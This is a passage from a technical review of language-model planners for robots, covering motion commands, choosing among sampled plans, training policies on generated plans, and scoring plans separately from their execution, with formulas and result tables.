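Motion commands work surprisingly well given how little information "move left" contains. Chen and colleagues noticed that the policy's response to such a command depends on the scene. When told to move left, an empty gripper usually goes left and down, towards something it can pick up, while a gripper holding an object may go left and up, towards a container. But if two objects lie in that direction, the policy may move the gripper towards the wrong one.

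This comparison is a little unfair to the higher-level styles. A person who issues "move left" and then "close the gripper" is doing planning that the policy would otherwise have to do, so some of the advantage of motion commands comes from closer supervision. The test measures how well the policy can perform when a skilled person directs it, which is an upper bound for a language model using the same commands.

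### What a model can do with the same choice

Chen and colleagues next replaced the person with Gemini 3.0, a general vision-language model. The robot averaged 64% progress on a set of multi-step tasks when Gemini could give only subtasks, and 84% when Gemini could choose from a wider range of styles. Progress is the share of scored steps completed, so the rate of fully completed tasks would be lower. The robot scored higher with the wider range on all ten instructions in the test.

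Progress rose most on "put the screw on the plate", from 30% to 80%. In one attempt with subtasks alone, Gemini instructed the robot to grasp the screw, but the robot picked up a corn cob. Gemini detected the mistake and instructed the robot to release the corn, but could then only repeat the instruction that had failed. A motion or a point would have given it another way to indicate the screw.

Even the wider set of formats excluded gripper traces, because Gemini wrote them poorly. The human had used traces well with the same kind of policy, so the limit here came from the planner. Anyone who had tested traces only with Gemini might have wrongly blamed the policy.

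Chen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before a command helps, an effect Language-World had not separated from that of notation. Telling Gemini to skip its reasoning lowered average progress from 84% to 78%, but with standard errors of about 4 points on each figure, the difference could be chance. A smaller model, which they had trained specifically to command the robot, depended on reasoning much more. Its success rate was 84.6% when it wrote a rationale before each command and 66.7% when it had learned to write the command alone. Neither model is much like PaLM 2, but the smaller model's result makes it more plausible that reasoning partly explains `chain_py`'s performance.

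### Points and words

Marking targets in the image seems to suit both the language model that plans and the policy that controls the robot. Lai and colleagues found that vision-language models mostly fail when they must write the gripper's position and rotation in three dimensions, and that a stronger model with more time to reason did not close the gap. The same models did much better when they gave subgoals in words to a vision-language-action model (VLA). With Gemini 3.8 Flash, also marking the target in the image improved the results further, to above those of the VLA alone.

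A comparison from October 2026 seems at first to contradict this. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their system, Orchestra, the same action sequences with two kinds of instruction. One identified each target with a point in the first image plus text, and the other described the target's location in words. They ran 100 simulated episodes for each combination and counted how many subtasks the robot completed in a row.

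| Task | Steps requested | Point and text | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 6 | 5.65 | 5.79 |
| Covering and uncovering blocks | 12 | 5.83 | 5.82 |

The points made essentially no difference. The robot was already close to the maximum on the button task, which left little room for improvement, but the block task had plenty of room and the result was the same.

However, Wen and colleagues varied the user's instruction to the planner, which was either a verbal description or a point. With either instruction, Orchestra writes a list of subtasks, finds the relevant objects in the current image, and gives the policy their outlines and coordinates along with the text, so the policy received much the same kind of input. The comparison shows that this planner handled a verbal description about as well as a point, but it doesn't test whether the policy would manage with words alone.

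Another of their experiments comes closer to that by removing the outlines and coordinates from the policy's input and keeping the text of each subtask. Across five kinds of task, the average number of subtasks completed per run fell from 7.35 to 6.01. The loss was greatest where successive steps involved different blocks, trays or covers in the same scene. On the covering task, the average fell from 5.82 to 3.81.

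## Sampling several plans and choosing one

A planner can write a different plan each time it receives the same request in the same format. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

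$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose that at temperature 1 the drawer plan begins with "open the gripper" 60% of the time, "move the gripper" 30% of the time and "close the gripper" 10% of the time. If each phrase were a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change these figures to 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so the plans come out almost identical.

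Each token also depends on all the tokens before it. One unlikely draw near the start can therefore lead to a completely different plan.

### The best of four plans in Language-World

Zentner and colleagues ran four plans for each task and format. The shaded band around each of their curves runs from the worst performance among the four plans to the best. The upper edge shows how a robot would perform if it always had the best of the four plans. A robot that runs the first plan it receives would usually fall somewhere within the band.

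Part of the band's width may come from luck, because the objects start in different places in each episode. Suppose four plans each have a 50% chance of succeeding in any episode, and each runs for ten episodes. On average, the highest score among the four will be 66% and the lowest 34%. Running more episodes would narrow this gap.

Zentner and colleagues trained policies using the best of four plans, written by the best combination of model and format. Their training results, including the success on every task after one demonstration, therefore apply to selected plans. Training on a single plan without selection would probably give worse results, but how much worse can't be estimated from the published figures.

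### How much extra samples can add

If each plan succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ plans succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 4$, this gives $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$. Three more requests to the planner would raise the best achievable success rate from 30% to 76%.

But an average of 30% can also come from a planner that always succeeds on 30% of tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Four samples then still give 30%, because a task that defeats the planner once defeats it every time. In general, if the planner's success rate on task $i$ is $p_i$, the formula has to be applied to each task before averaging over all $n$ tasks:

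$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the less the extra samples add.

Per-task data can distinguish these situations. For 50 tasks with four plans each, counting the successful plans for each task would give roughly these results:

| Successful plans out of four | Tasks, if every plan has a 30% chance | Tasks, if 30% always succeed and the rest never do |
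|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 35 |
| 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 |

Both columns have the same average, so a single overall success rate doesn't distinguish them. With only four plans per task, a hard task can also look impossible. If 10% of plans for a task work, all four sampled plans will fail 66% of the time.

### Picking the good plan

The robot reaches the 76% success rate only if it always picks a working plan when at least one of the four works. If it picks at random, its success rate stays at 30%.

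Most real methods of choosing fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. When 30% of plans are good, it accepts 41% of all plans, and 66% of those are good. If a robot runs the first accepted plan out of four, and fails when the checker rejects all four, it will succeed 58% of the time. Unlimited samples would raise this only to 66%, because the checker would still accept 20% of bad plans.

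A trial run in simulation is probably the most reliable check. It tests the plan together with the skills that carry it out, so it can reveal both missing steps and objects that are out of reach. This is easy in Language-World because the robot already operates in simulation. For a real kitchen, someone would first have to build a simulated copy with every object in the right place.

A system can choose a plan without a simulator by sampling several and taking the most common one. This assumes that correct plans resemble each other and mistakes vary. The method fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it produces a correct plan. If 40% of plans leave out the same step and 30% are correct, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the faulty plan. Free-text plans also rarely match word for word, so the system needs a way to decide which ones count as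 the same.

Engineers can also train a network on past attempts to estimate whether a plan or action will succeed. These estimates are quick to compute, but they can be far too high in situations unlike the training data. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates makes this problem worse, because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad plan to get a high score by mistake.

### The shooting planner

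*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the shooting planner, which uses learned estimates but tries to screen out the unreliable ones. The planner first appeared in *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023). The robot can pick up an object, place it, pull it with a hook or push it. Given an instruction such as "put one box on the rack", the planner works as follows.

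1. The language model turns the instruction into goals that software can check, such as `on(red box, rack)`. If any box will do, it lists one goal per box.
2. The model writes $K$ complete sequences of skills in a single reply. Lin and colleagues used $K = 5$ and a temperature of zero, so the variety comes from asking for five plans at once rather than from random draws.
3. For each plan, a search procedure chooses the exact grasps, positions and distances, while learned models predict where the objects will be after each skill. The search considers the whole sequence, so it can pick a grasp on the hook that suits the later pull.
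4. The planner discards any plan whose predicted results never meet a goal. It cuts the others short at the point where they do.
5. For each skill, a network estimates the chance of success in the predicted situation. The planner multiplies these estimates together.
6. Eight versions of each network make the same estimate. If they disagree too much about any skill, the planner treats the situation as unfamiliar and drops the plan.
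7. The robot runs the remaining plan with the highest estimate. If no plan remains, the planner reports a failure.

If $s_t$ is the predicted situation before skill $t$, $a_t^*$ the chosen movement and $Q_t$ the network's estimate, the score for a plan of $H$ skills is

$$\hat{p} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t^*)$$

The skills' average success rates were 99% for picking, 90% for placing, 86% for pulling and 97% for pushing. With these rates, a plan to pick up the hook, pull a box closer, put the hook down, pick up the box and place it on the rack would score about $0.99 \times 0.86 \times 0.90 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.68$. Picking up the box directly and placing it would score 0.89. But if the box is out of reach, the estimate for picking it up should drop to nearly zero, and the longer plan would score higher.

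Step 6 screens out requests such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding. The networks weren't trained on such cases and sometimes gave them high scores.

Lin and colleagues tested the planner on six simulated tasks with ten starting layouts each. For three of the tasks, the text description of the scene contained enough information for the language model to write a workable plan. The shooting planner did well on these three and succeeded every time on one. Versions of SayCan and of Inner Monologue, a similar system that also gives the model updates on the scene, never succeeded more than 20% of the time.

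Choosing among five plans explains only a little of that gap. Lin and colleagues also tested a greedy search, which builds a single plan one skill at a time, using the same movement search and success estimates as the shooting planner. It matched the shooting planner on one of the three tasks and did slightly worse on the other two. With ten runs per task, a slight difference could come from a single run.

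On the other three tasks, the description did not include whether a box was within reach. The shooting planner found no acceptable plan in 80% of runs. It succeeded in 10% of runs on one task and in none on the other two, whereas greedy search succeeded in 40% to 60%. Presumably the five plans often shared a mistake, such as leaving out the hook, in which case sampling five plans was no better than sampling one.

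The full Text2Motion system tries the shooting planner first. If that fails, it adds one skill by greedy search and tries the shooting planner again from the predicted result. The system succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for the earlier methods. On the two hardest tasks, every successful plan needed both the shooting planner and greedy search.

Agia repeats these results, so they still describe language models from 2022. A current model with visual input of the scene might well propose using the hook without help, but that would improve the plans rather than the choice between them.

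### Merging nine programs

A system can also combine several candidate plans instead of picking one. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot system that writes its plans as programs and revises them over several turns. At each turn, the system requests nine candidate programs, and another call to a language model merges them into one. To make the candidates differ, Fu and colleagues queried either Gemini 3 Pro at nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, or Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 three times each.

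The merging prompt tells the model to assume that no candidate is fully correct and to prefer explicit checks over assumptions. After the first turn, each candidate also includes a vote on whether the task is finished, and the merging model receives the vote count.

The best-of-$k$ formula doesn't limit how often a merged program can succeed. Merging can combine a good grasp from one candidate with a check that it lacked from another, producing a program that works even when all nine candidates would have failed. It can also break a candidate that would have worked.

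Fu and colleagues ran the three-model version 100 times on each of seven simulated tasks:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Wiping up a spill | 100% |
| Stacking a cube | 98% |
| Lifting a cube | 97% |
| Restacking cubes | 89% |
| Lifting with two arms | 74% |
| Handing over between two arms | 20% |
| Inserting a peg | 0% |

The robot system averaged 68.3%, while programs by experienced human programmers averaged 88.5% in a single turn. The system also had a library of reusable functions and received a written description of how the scene changed after each turn, so its average doesn't measure the effect of sampling alone.

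The differences between tasks are more informative. Fu and colleagues argue that failures often come from too little exploration rather than a lack of ability. That may be true of the cube tasks, but sampling nine candidates per turn produced no successful peg insertions in 100 trials. They also say that generated programs are brittle when a task needs continuous visual correction, as insertion does. Merging the candidates won't remove that weakness if they all share it.

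Stricter checking didn't help either. The system sometimes failed because it misjudged whether it had finished, so Fu and colleagues tried a prompt that required explicit evidence of completion, but the average fell to 65.4%.

The main comparison of 12 models allows only one attempt per trial and uses no merging, so it is a better guide to how a typical generated program performs than a best-of-four result would be.

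### Checking actions against the written step

Sampling more plans doesn't help if the robot already has a good plan but doesn't follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the written step and sample the actions instead. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to write a plan before acting. On familiar tasks, one version of this policy always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements.

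The policy first writes a step, such as "pick up the soup". It then produces up to ten action sequences for that step, each in its own copy of the simulator and each ending when the policy is ready to write another step. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, judges whether the robot completed the written step by comparing images from before and after each sequence. The robot uses the first sequence that passes.

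With the largest training set, this check raised success from 89% to 97% on familiar tasks, from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar tasks, and from 25% to 45% when the camera angle and background changed. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of sequences from one to ten. Success rose throughout, but each added sequence helped less than the one before. This is the closest available measurement of how success changes with the number of plans, although the samples are movements for one plan. Fu and colleagues used a fixed number, nine.

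We can roughly compare the results for individual tasks with the best-of-$k$ formula. The last column gives the formula's success rate for ten independent attempts at the whole task, assuming the picker always picks a successful attempt if there is one.

| New task | One sequence per step | Up to ten per step | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket | 30% | 82% | 97% |
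| Alphabet soup and butter in the basket | 42% | 60% | over 99% |
| Red mug on the plate, pudding to its right | 14% | 38% | 78% |
| Wine bottle in the bottom drawer, then close it | 14% | 20% | 78% |
| Milk and tomato sauce in the basket | 2% | 4% | 18% |

The robot fell short of the formula on all five, even though choosing again at every step should be easier than choosing among whole attempts. Either the same failures recur across samples, or GPT-4o picks badly, or both. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object and did worse when objects hid one another. They also note that checking can't help if none of the ten sequences works. With their smallest training set, the check made no real difference on new combinations, where the success rate was 18% without it and 16% with it.

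Wu and colleagues compared this with V-GPS, which uses a learned estimate of success to choose among short bursts of movement. V-GPS helped a little on familiar tasks, raising the ordinary π0 policy's score from 85% to 87%. On new combinations, π0 scored 16% with or without V-GPS, and in the example they show, the estimates were much too high. The two selection methods were used with different policies, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the worry that learned estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

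Sampling ten sequences instead of one increased the average computing time per action step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, during which the policy continued with the other sequences.

A real robot would probably gain less, because in these tests the copies of the simulator predicted each outcome with the same physics that later determined success. Once a sequence passed, Wu and colleagues set all the copies to its final state and continued from there, so the prediction could never be wrong. On a real robot, a learned model or a digital replica of the scene would have to predict the outcome, and the robot could still drop the soup while executing a sequence that had passed the check.

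## Training a policy to follow generated plans

Besides picking a better plan, engineers can change the policy itself by training it on plans and demonstrations together, so that it learns which movements go with each step. Zentner and Ichter call their version "plan-conditioned behavioural cloning". It needs no scripted skills, because a network far smaller than the language model learns to act on the plan.

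### From plan to movement

At every step, the system turns the plan and the current state into an action.

1. An encoder turns each skill description in the plan, such as "close the gripper", into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. Language-World's query function checks each condition against the current state and gives it a score.
3. A softmax, the formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, converts these scores into weights that add up to one.
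4. The network multiplies each skill vector by its weight and adds the results into a single vector.
5. An action decoder takes this mixed vector and the current state, and outputs an action.

If skill $i$ has vector $u_i$ and its condition has score $g_i$, and $x$ is the current state, the steps are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad a = D_\theta(\bar{u}, x)$$

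where $D_\theta$ is the action decoder. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to shrink the average squared difference between its action and the demonstrated action $a^*$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert D_\theta(\bar{u}, x) - a^* \big\rVert^2$$

Every operation here is differentiable, so the same training could also improve a vision model that checked the conditions. Zentner and Ichter didn't try this, and their results again assume perfect perception. They describe the general method as training the skill encoder too, but say they fine-tuned only the action decoder in their experiments.

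### The drawer with a closed gripper

When the gripper is closed and away from the drawer handle, only the first two of the plan's five conditions hold. Zentner and Ichter don't give the score scale, so this example assumes that a true condition scores 1 and a false one scores 0. The table also gives the weights a moment later, once the fingers have opened and only the second condition holds.

| Skill | Weight with fingers closed | Weight with fingers open |
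|---|---|---|
| open the gripper | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| move the gripper above the drawer handle | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| move the gripper down around the drawer handle | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| close the gripper | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| pull the drawer open | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The skills that don't apply still make up 36% of the mixture at first and 60% later. With scores of 10 and 0, their share would be close to zero. The soft weights needn't be a problem, though, because the decoder trains on these mixtures and can learn to respond strongly to small differences.

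In this plan, the first condition can't hold unless the second one does, so "open the gripper" always ties with "move the gripper above the drawer handle". The decoder receives a blend of both, and its response depends on the demonstrations. These skills are compatible, since the fingers can open while the arm moves. Two skills that moved the arm in opposite directions would cause more trouble, because the decoder would have no basis for choosing between them unless the training data covered a similar conflict.

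The order of the rows also doesn't affect the sum, so reversing the drawer plan would change nothing, and an earlier row can't take priority over a later one. To keep the arm still until the fingers open, the second condition would have to be "the gripper is open and not near the drawer handle".

The robot also keeps acting when the plan is missing a row. If the plan omits "close the gripper", none of the four remaining conditions holds when the open fingers are around the handle. If the four skills score equally, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the decoder still outputs an action. If the demonstrations include the gripper closing at this point, the decoder can learn to close it anyway.

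### Plans compared with one-sentence descriptions

To test whether the plans helped, Zentner and Ichter trained a second kind of policy that received only the task's one-sentence description and the current state. They trained both kinds with the same data, loss and optimiser, and repeated the training with four random seeds. The plans were the best of four samples.

| Setting | Demonstrations of each MT10 task | Demonstrations of each of the 50 tasks | Policies trained |
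|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 100 | 0 | one for all tasks |
| Few-shot | 0 | 10 | one for all tasks |
| One-shot | 100 | 1 | one per task |

In the zero-shot and few-shot settings, the policy with plans succeeded more often across many tasks than the policy with descriptions. Training a policy to follow the plans also worked better than running them with scripted skills. In the one-shot setting, the extra demonstration greatly improved success on several tasks, and the policy had at least some successes on every task, although the objects and goals moved between episodes. Zentner and Ichter plotted and described these results but did not give average success rates, so the size of the plans' advantage is hard to state.

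The first setting is also only loosely "zero-shot". The 50 test tasks include the ten MT10 tasks, for which the policy had 100 demonstrations each, so only the other 40 were new to it.

A plausible reason for the advantage is that plans reuse phrases. "Close the gripper" can appear in the plans for many tasks, so the decoder gets a lot of practice with it, while "push the button on the coffee machine" describes just one task. But the plan also gave the policy the results of the condition checks, which cover fixed objects such as walls that the policy's ordinary observations can leave out. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the oracle that answered the checks. Training a policy on mismatched plans from other tasks would have helped separate the two explanations, but Zentner and Ichter report no such test.

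### One new demonstration among a thousand old ones

Each one-shot policy learned from 1,000 demonstrations of the ten base tasks and one demonstration of its target task. Simply pooling them would have made the target task about 0.1% of the training data.

They used 1:1 mixing instead. A network learns from small batches of examples, and in each batch half the examples came from the target demonstration and half came evenly from the base tasks. A batch of 180 would hold 90 examples from the target task and nine from each base task. In effect, the policy minimised

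$$L = \frac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{target}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} L_b$$

where $L_b$ is the loss on base task $b$. In the other two settings, every task had an equal share of each batch.

If all the demonstrations are equally long, each moment of the new one appears 1,000 times as often as each moment of an old one. This much repetition would normally lead a network to memorise one path through one arrangement of objects. The base tasks counteract this because the same decoder must also produce correct reaching, grasping and pushing movements from many other positions. Zentner and Ichter credit the base tasks with the policy's success when the target objects moved.

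However, the one-shot policies had two advantages that could explain their gain over the zero-shot policy. Each had an extra demonstration and specialised in one task, whereas the zero-shot policy had to handle all 50.

### Demonstrations can hide a bad plan

The loss compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated actions, so it doesn't penalize departures from the plan's text. Suppose the fourth row of the drawer plan says "open the gripper" when it should say "close the gripper". In the demonstrations, the gripper closes whenever that row's condition holds. The decoder can learn to close the gripper in response to "open" in this situation, using the current state to distinguish it from situations where the word has its usual meaning.

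Few-shot training can help the policy open the drawer despite a mistake in the plan, so the success rate after training no longer depends much on that mistake. Few-shot results are therefore weak evidence about plan quality. The zero-shot results on the 40 new tasks are better evidence, because the policy had no demonstrations of those tasks with which to correct their plans. Even there, a failure may come from the decoder rather than the plan.

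One demonstration probably didn't repair every flaw in the plans, since Zentner and Ichter expected better plans to raise their one-shot results further. Xie and colleagues found that a policy can also succeed by ignoring its plan, so a success rate alone doesn't show whether the flaws were repaired or the plan was ignored.

### Reinforcement learning with right and wrong plans

An older system provides more direct evidence that learning can make up for a bad plan. *Plan-Seq-Learn*, by Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward, to carry out plans written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Each step of a plan paired a place to go with a condition for ending the step. For a task with two nuts and two pegs, the plan was to grasp the silver nut, place it on the silver peg, and do the same with the gold ones.

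At each step, a vision model located the object, and a motion planner brought the arm close to the object along a collision-free path. The learned policy then controlled the arm until the step's end condition was met. The same policy handled every step and learned only from the reward for the whole task.

After 10,000 training episodes, the system succeeded on the two-nut task 96% of the time. A version of SayCan that also planned with GPT-4, but used hand-written picking and placing skills, succeeded 23% of the time. Over seven tasks with three to ten steps, the system averaged 95% and SayCan 37%. Both used the same language model, so most of the gap presumably came from execution.

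The learned policy also made up for errors in the objects' estimated positions. Dalal and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.025 to the estimates in a task where the robot puts a can in a bin. The SayCan version's success rate fell from 100% to 27%, while the learned policy's stayed at 100%.

Dalal and colleagues then trained the policy on deliberately incorrect plans for three two-step tasks from Meta-World. In some cases it still learned to solve the task, though more slowly, and did about as well as reinforcement learning without any plan. The plan only determined where the arm went and when each step ended, so the policy could still learn to reach the reward from a bad starting position. They warn that the policy can do little if the plan is entirely wrong or the arm goes to the wrong object.

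Policies trained with correct and incorrect plans can thus reach similar success rates. The number of attempts they need to reach those rates is more informative, but studies that report only final performance omit it.

The published success rates also come from plans that had been cleaned up. GPT-4 sometimes invented objects or end conditions, which Dalal and colleagues deleted before training without reporting how many there were. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only model they tried that planned every task correctly. The alternatives included GPT-3 and Llama 2, so that comparison is long out of date.

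### When the run-time plan differs from the training plan

A policy can learn from demonstrations to handle only the kinds of error that are present during training. In many systems, a person or a script writes the plans used in training, but a model writes the plans the robot receives later. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the policy trains on correct low-level instructions from a dataset and then receives generated ones at run time.

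*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) requires the planner's output to match exactly the fields the policy received in training, since any difference gives the policy unfamiliar input. Such mismatches are easy to spot, but a difference in timing is harder to notice because every word of the plan can still be correct.

Peschl, Mazzaglia and Dijkman (2025), in *From Code to Action*, studied timing in ClevrSkills, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as stacking and pushing objects. Its scripted controllers record the line of code behind each movement, which gives perfectly timed subtask labels. The researchers trained a vision-language model to write this code and a separate policy to turn it into movements. They withheld the overall instruction from the policy so that it had to rely on the code for the current subtask.

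Policies trained on the script's perfectly timed labels did significantly worse than policies trained on labels that the planner had written for the same recordings. The planner tended to issue the pick command earlier than the script did. If the script switches to picking at step 40 and the planner switches at step 37, a policy trained on the script's labels has never received a pick command in the states from steps 37 to 39, but it receives one there at run time.

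Peschl and colleagues propose this mismatch as a possible explanation, and another of their results supports it. When they randomly shifted the start and end of the perfect labels by up to three steps, the problem shrank, even though the labels were less accurate. Labels from the planner did about as well as the shifted ones on one of the two test tasks and slightly better on the other. On average, the best data came from new demonstrations recorded while the planner directed the scripted controllers, but this takes more work.

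The policy produces eight movements at a time, and a new subtask can begin before all eight are carried out. Peschl and colleagues therefore discard the remaining movements whenever the planner switches subtasks. Without this rule, the policy succeeded less often on both placing tasks they tested.

With planner-written labels, the full system averaged 64% over ten tasks, against 28% for a policy that received only the task instruction. The same planner averaged 81% with the scripted controllers, so the learned movements probably account for most of the remaining shortfall. The comparison with the instruction-only policy somewhat favors the plans, because three of the ten tasks were new to both policies but the planner had trained on 500 recordings of each of those three.

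### A policy can adapt too closely to its planner

If matching the planner's tendencies helps a policy, the policy may come to depend on them. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, but their planner generates pictures of subgoals, so the result applies to language plans only by analogy.

Researchers first trained a planner and a controller on human demonstrations of 34 tasks in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark. They ran the pair, kept the successful attempts, and trained new versions of both on a set of these as large as the original set of demonstrations. Then they tested every pairing of old and new planners and controllers. The table gives the average number of tasks each pairing completed in a row, out of five.

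| | Original controller | Adapted controller |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| Adapted planner | 2.45 | 2.89 |

The original controller could get closer to the adapted planner's subgoals, but that pair completed the fewest tasks. Grislain and colleagues explain that several motions can fit the same subgoal image, and that the original controller had learned the motions that went with human subgoals.

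Both controllers were also given correct subgoals taken from expert recordings. The original controller succeeded on 90.0% of single tasks and the adapted one on 87.6%, so adapting to an imperfect planner had made the controller slightly worse at following good plans. Measuring the planner's errors by swapping in perfect subgoals may therefore underestimate them, because the swap also gives the adapted controller unfamiliar input.

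A policy that follows plans closely is also more vulnerable to the planner's mistakes. In *See Less, Specify More*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) trained a version of π0.5 on detailed subtask instructions. If the planner issues the wrong subtask, their policy will usually attempt it and won't recover by itself. Dalal and colleagues' policy could sometimes work around a bad plan because it kept learning from the task's reward, but the π0.5 policy receives no reward signal while it runs.

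### Smaller gains with current VLAs

The large improvements in Language-World and ClevrSkills came from fairly small policies trained on limited data. Policies that start from a pretrained VLA seem to gain much less. When Wu, Matsushima and Ota added only their rewritten instructions to π0.5 on CALVIN, the average number of tasks completed in a row rose from 3.92 to 3.95. CALVIN already splits its tasks into stages, so rewriting the instructions added little. Their full method raised average subtask success on real robots from 54.2% to 79.0%, but it also trained the policy to rely on fewer parts of the image, so the gain can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

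*PDRVLA* (2026) had a VLA write its own current subtask and add it to the instruction. Success on LIBERO-Plus, which varies LIBERO's lighting, camera angle and other conditions, rose from 89.93% to 90.23%. The same model wrote and used the subtask, so the extra text may have contained little that the policy couldn't already work out.

Detailed instructions can even make the outcome worse. *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, tested the pretrained policies π0.5 and OpenWAM. Under both visual conditions tested, average joint success, a stricter score than task success, was lower when the policies were steered with detailed instructions during the task than when they were given the task instruction alone.

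## Scoring plans separately from their execution

Researchers have scored plans separately from robot behaviour since the early language-model planners. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked GPT-3 to plan household activities in a simulator. They counted a plan as executable if software could parse every step and no step broke the simulator's rules, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. People judged separately whether the steps would complete the task. On average, they rated 77.9% of GPT-3's plans correct, but only 7.8% were executable. When a second model replaced each step with the most similar allowed action, 73.1% became executable and the correctness rating fell to 66.1%. The study assumed a controller that could perform each step. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested SayCan on a real robot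 with 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen it planned 84% of them correctly and completed 74%, and in a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. On 21 extra requests involving a drawer, every plan was correct but the robot completed only 33%.

Evaluators can separate planning from execution by judging each plan against a reference, then running the whole system on the same tasks and comparing the success rates. Assuming SayCan never completed a task with a wrong plan, it carried out 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. Its planning accuracy hardly changed between the kitchens, so most of the drop in task success came from the robot's skills.

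A plan's score depends on which plans count as correct. SayCan's three raters could approve any valid order of steps, whereas a single fixed answer would penalize a robot for fetching the sponge before throwing away the can. The policy may not have learned to perform even a correct subtask, so *TouchWorld* (2026), a system for robot hands with touch sensors, reports the correctness of subtasks separately from the policy's success at them. *VRBench* (2026) scores proposed gripper paths without running them, in about a tenth of the time it takes to run the tasks, but its scores are not probabilities of success and can't account for an object that slips during transport.

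### LADDER's offline scores

*LADDER*, from October 2026, applies this design to current models. It has 145 simulated tabletop tasks with one to ten subgoals each, and every system ran 2,024 episodes. Most longer tasks extend a shorter one in the same scene, for example by adding the spoon to "put the carrot on the plate". Some tasks specify an order, an intermediate stop for an object, or objects to exclude. Scripted controllers completed every layout beforehand, so failures can't be due to unreachable objects.

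In the offline planning test, each model wrote a list of subgoals from the first camera image and the instruction. A plan was correct only if its pairs of objects and destinations matched the simulator's list exactly, including repeats. The subgoals could be in any order, but requiring the right order on the 47 tasks where it mattered changed no model's result.

The researchers also showed the models 562 images recorded partway through tasks and asked which subgoals were complete. In the last column below, an image counts as correct only if the model judged every subgoal correctly.

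| Model | Correct plans | Finished subgoals recognized | Unfinished subgoals recognized | Whole scene judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 72.8% | 86.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 71.1% | 86.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.0% | 69.0% | 79.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.3% | 68.6% | 87.9% | 61.0% |

These models scored nearly the same on the planning test, even though Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model that runs locally. Tracking the scene was much harder, but the scoring exaggerates the weakness because a scene counts as correct only if every subgoal is judged correctly. A model that judged each of five subgoals correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 70% of whole scenes right.

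### Execution with generated and correct subgoals

In *LADDER*'s main test of a learned policy, Gemini 3.7 Flash writes the subgoals once, and the policy receives them one at a time. When the gripper opens after a grasp or a time limit passes, Gemini judges from a new image whether the current subgoal is complete. If Gemini judges it complete, the system moves to the next subgoal. Otherwise, it tells the policy to try again. The system completed 25.0% of episodes, compared with 11.0% for the policy alone.

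The policies then received the correct subgoals, and the simulator detected when each was complete. Success rose by about 4.5 points, to only 29.6%. The gain is probably real (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.6 points), but about 70% of episodes still failed even with correct plans, so a better planner could raise success only slightly with these policies.

The offline score is consistent with this result. If 6.9% of plans are wrong and each wrong plan causes its task to fail, success should drop from 29.6% to about 27.6%. The other 2.6 points of the decline would come from errors in checking and switching. This split is rough because the test corrected the subgoals and the switching together.

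The 29.6% also isn't a strict upper limit. *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a new plan when a subgoal fails. In *LADDER*, this system did about as well overall as the one that only retried. But with a different policy, Cosmos-3, VoLo completed 25.6% of episodes on one group of tasks, compared with 22.2% for correct subgoals and perfect detection. The time allowed before setting a subgoal aside suited π0.5, but Cosmos-3 was slower.

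Planners might help more if the policy could follow more kinds of command. *LADDER*'s subgoals are all short sentences about placing an object. The person directing a Steerable Policy could also use points and small movements as commands, and completed nearly every task.

### Checking and retrying

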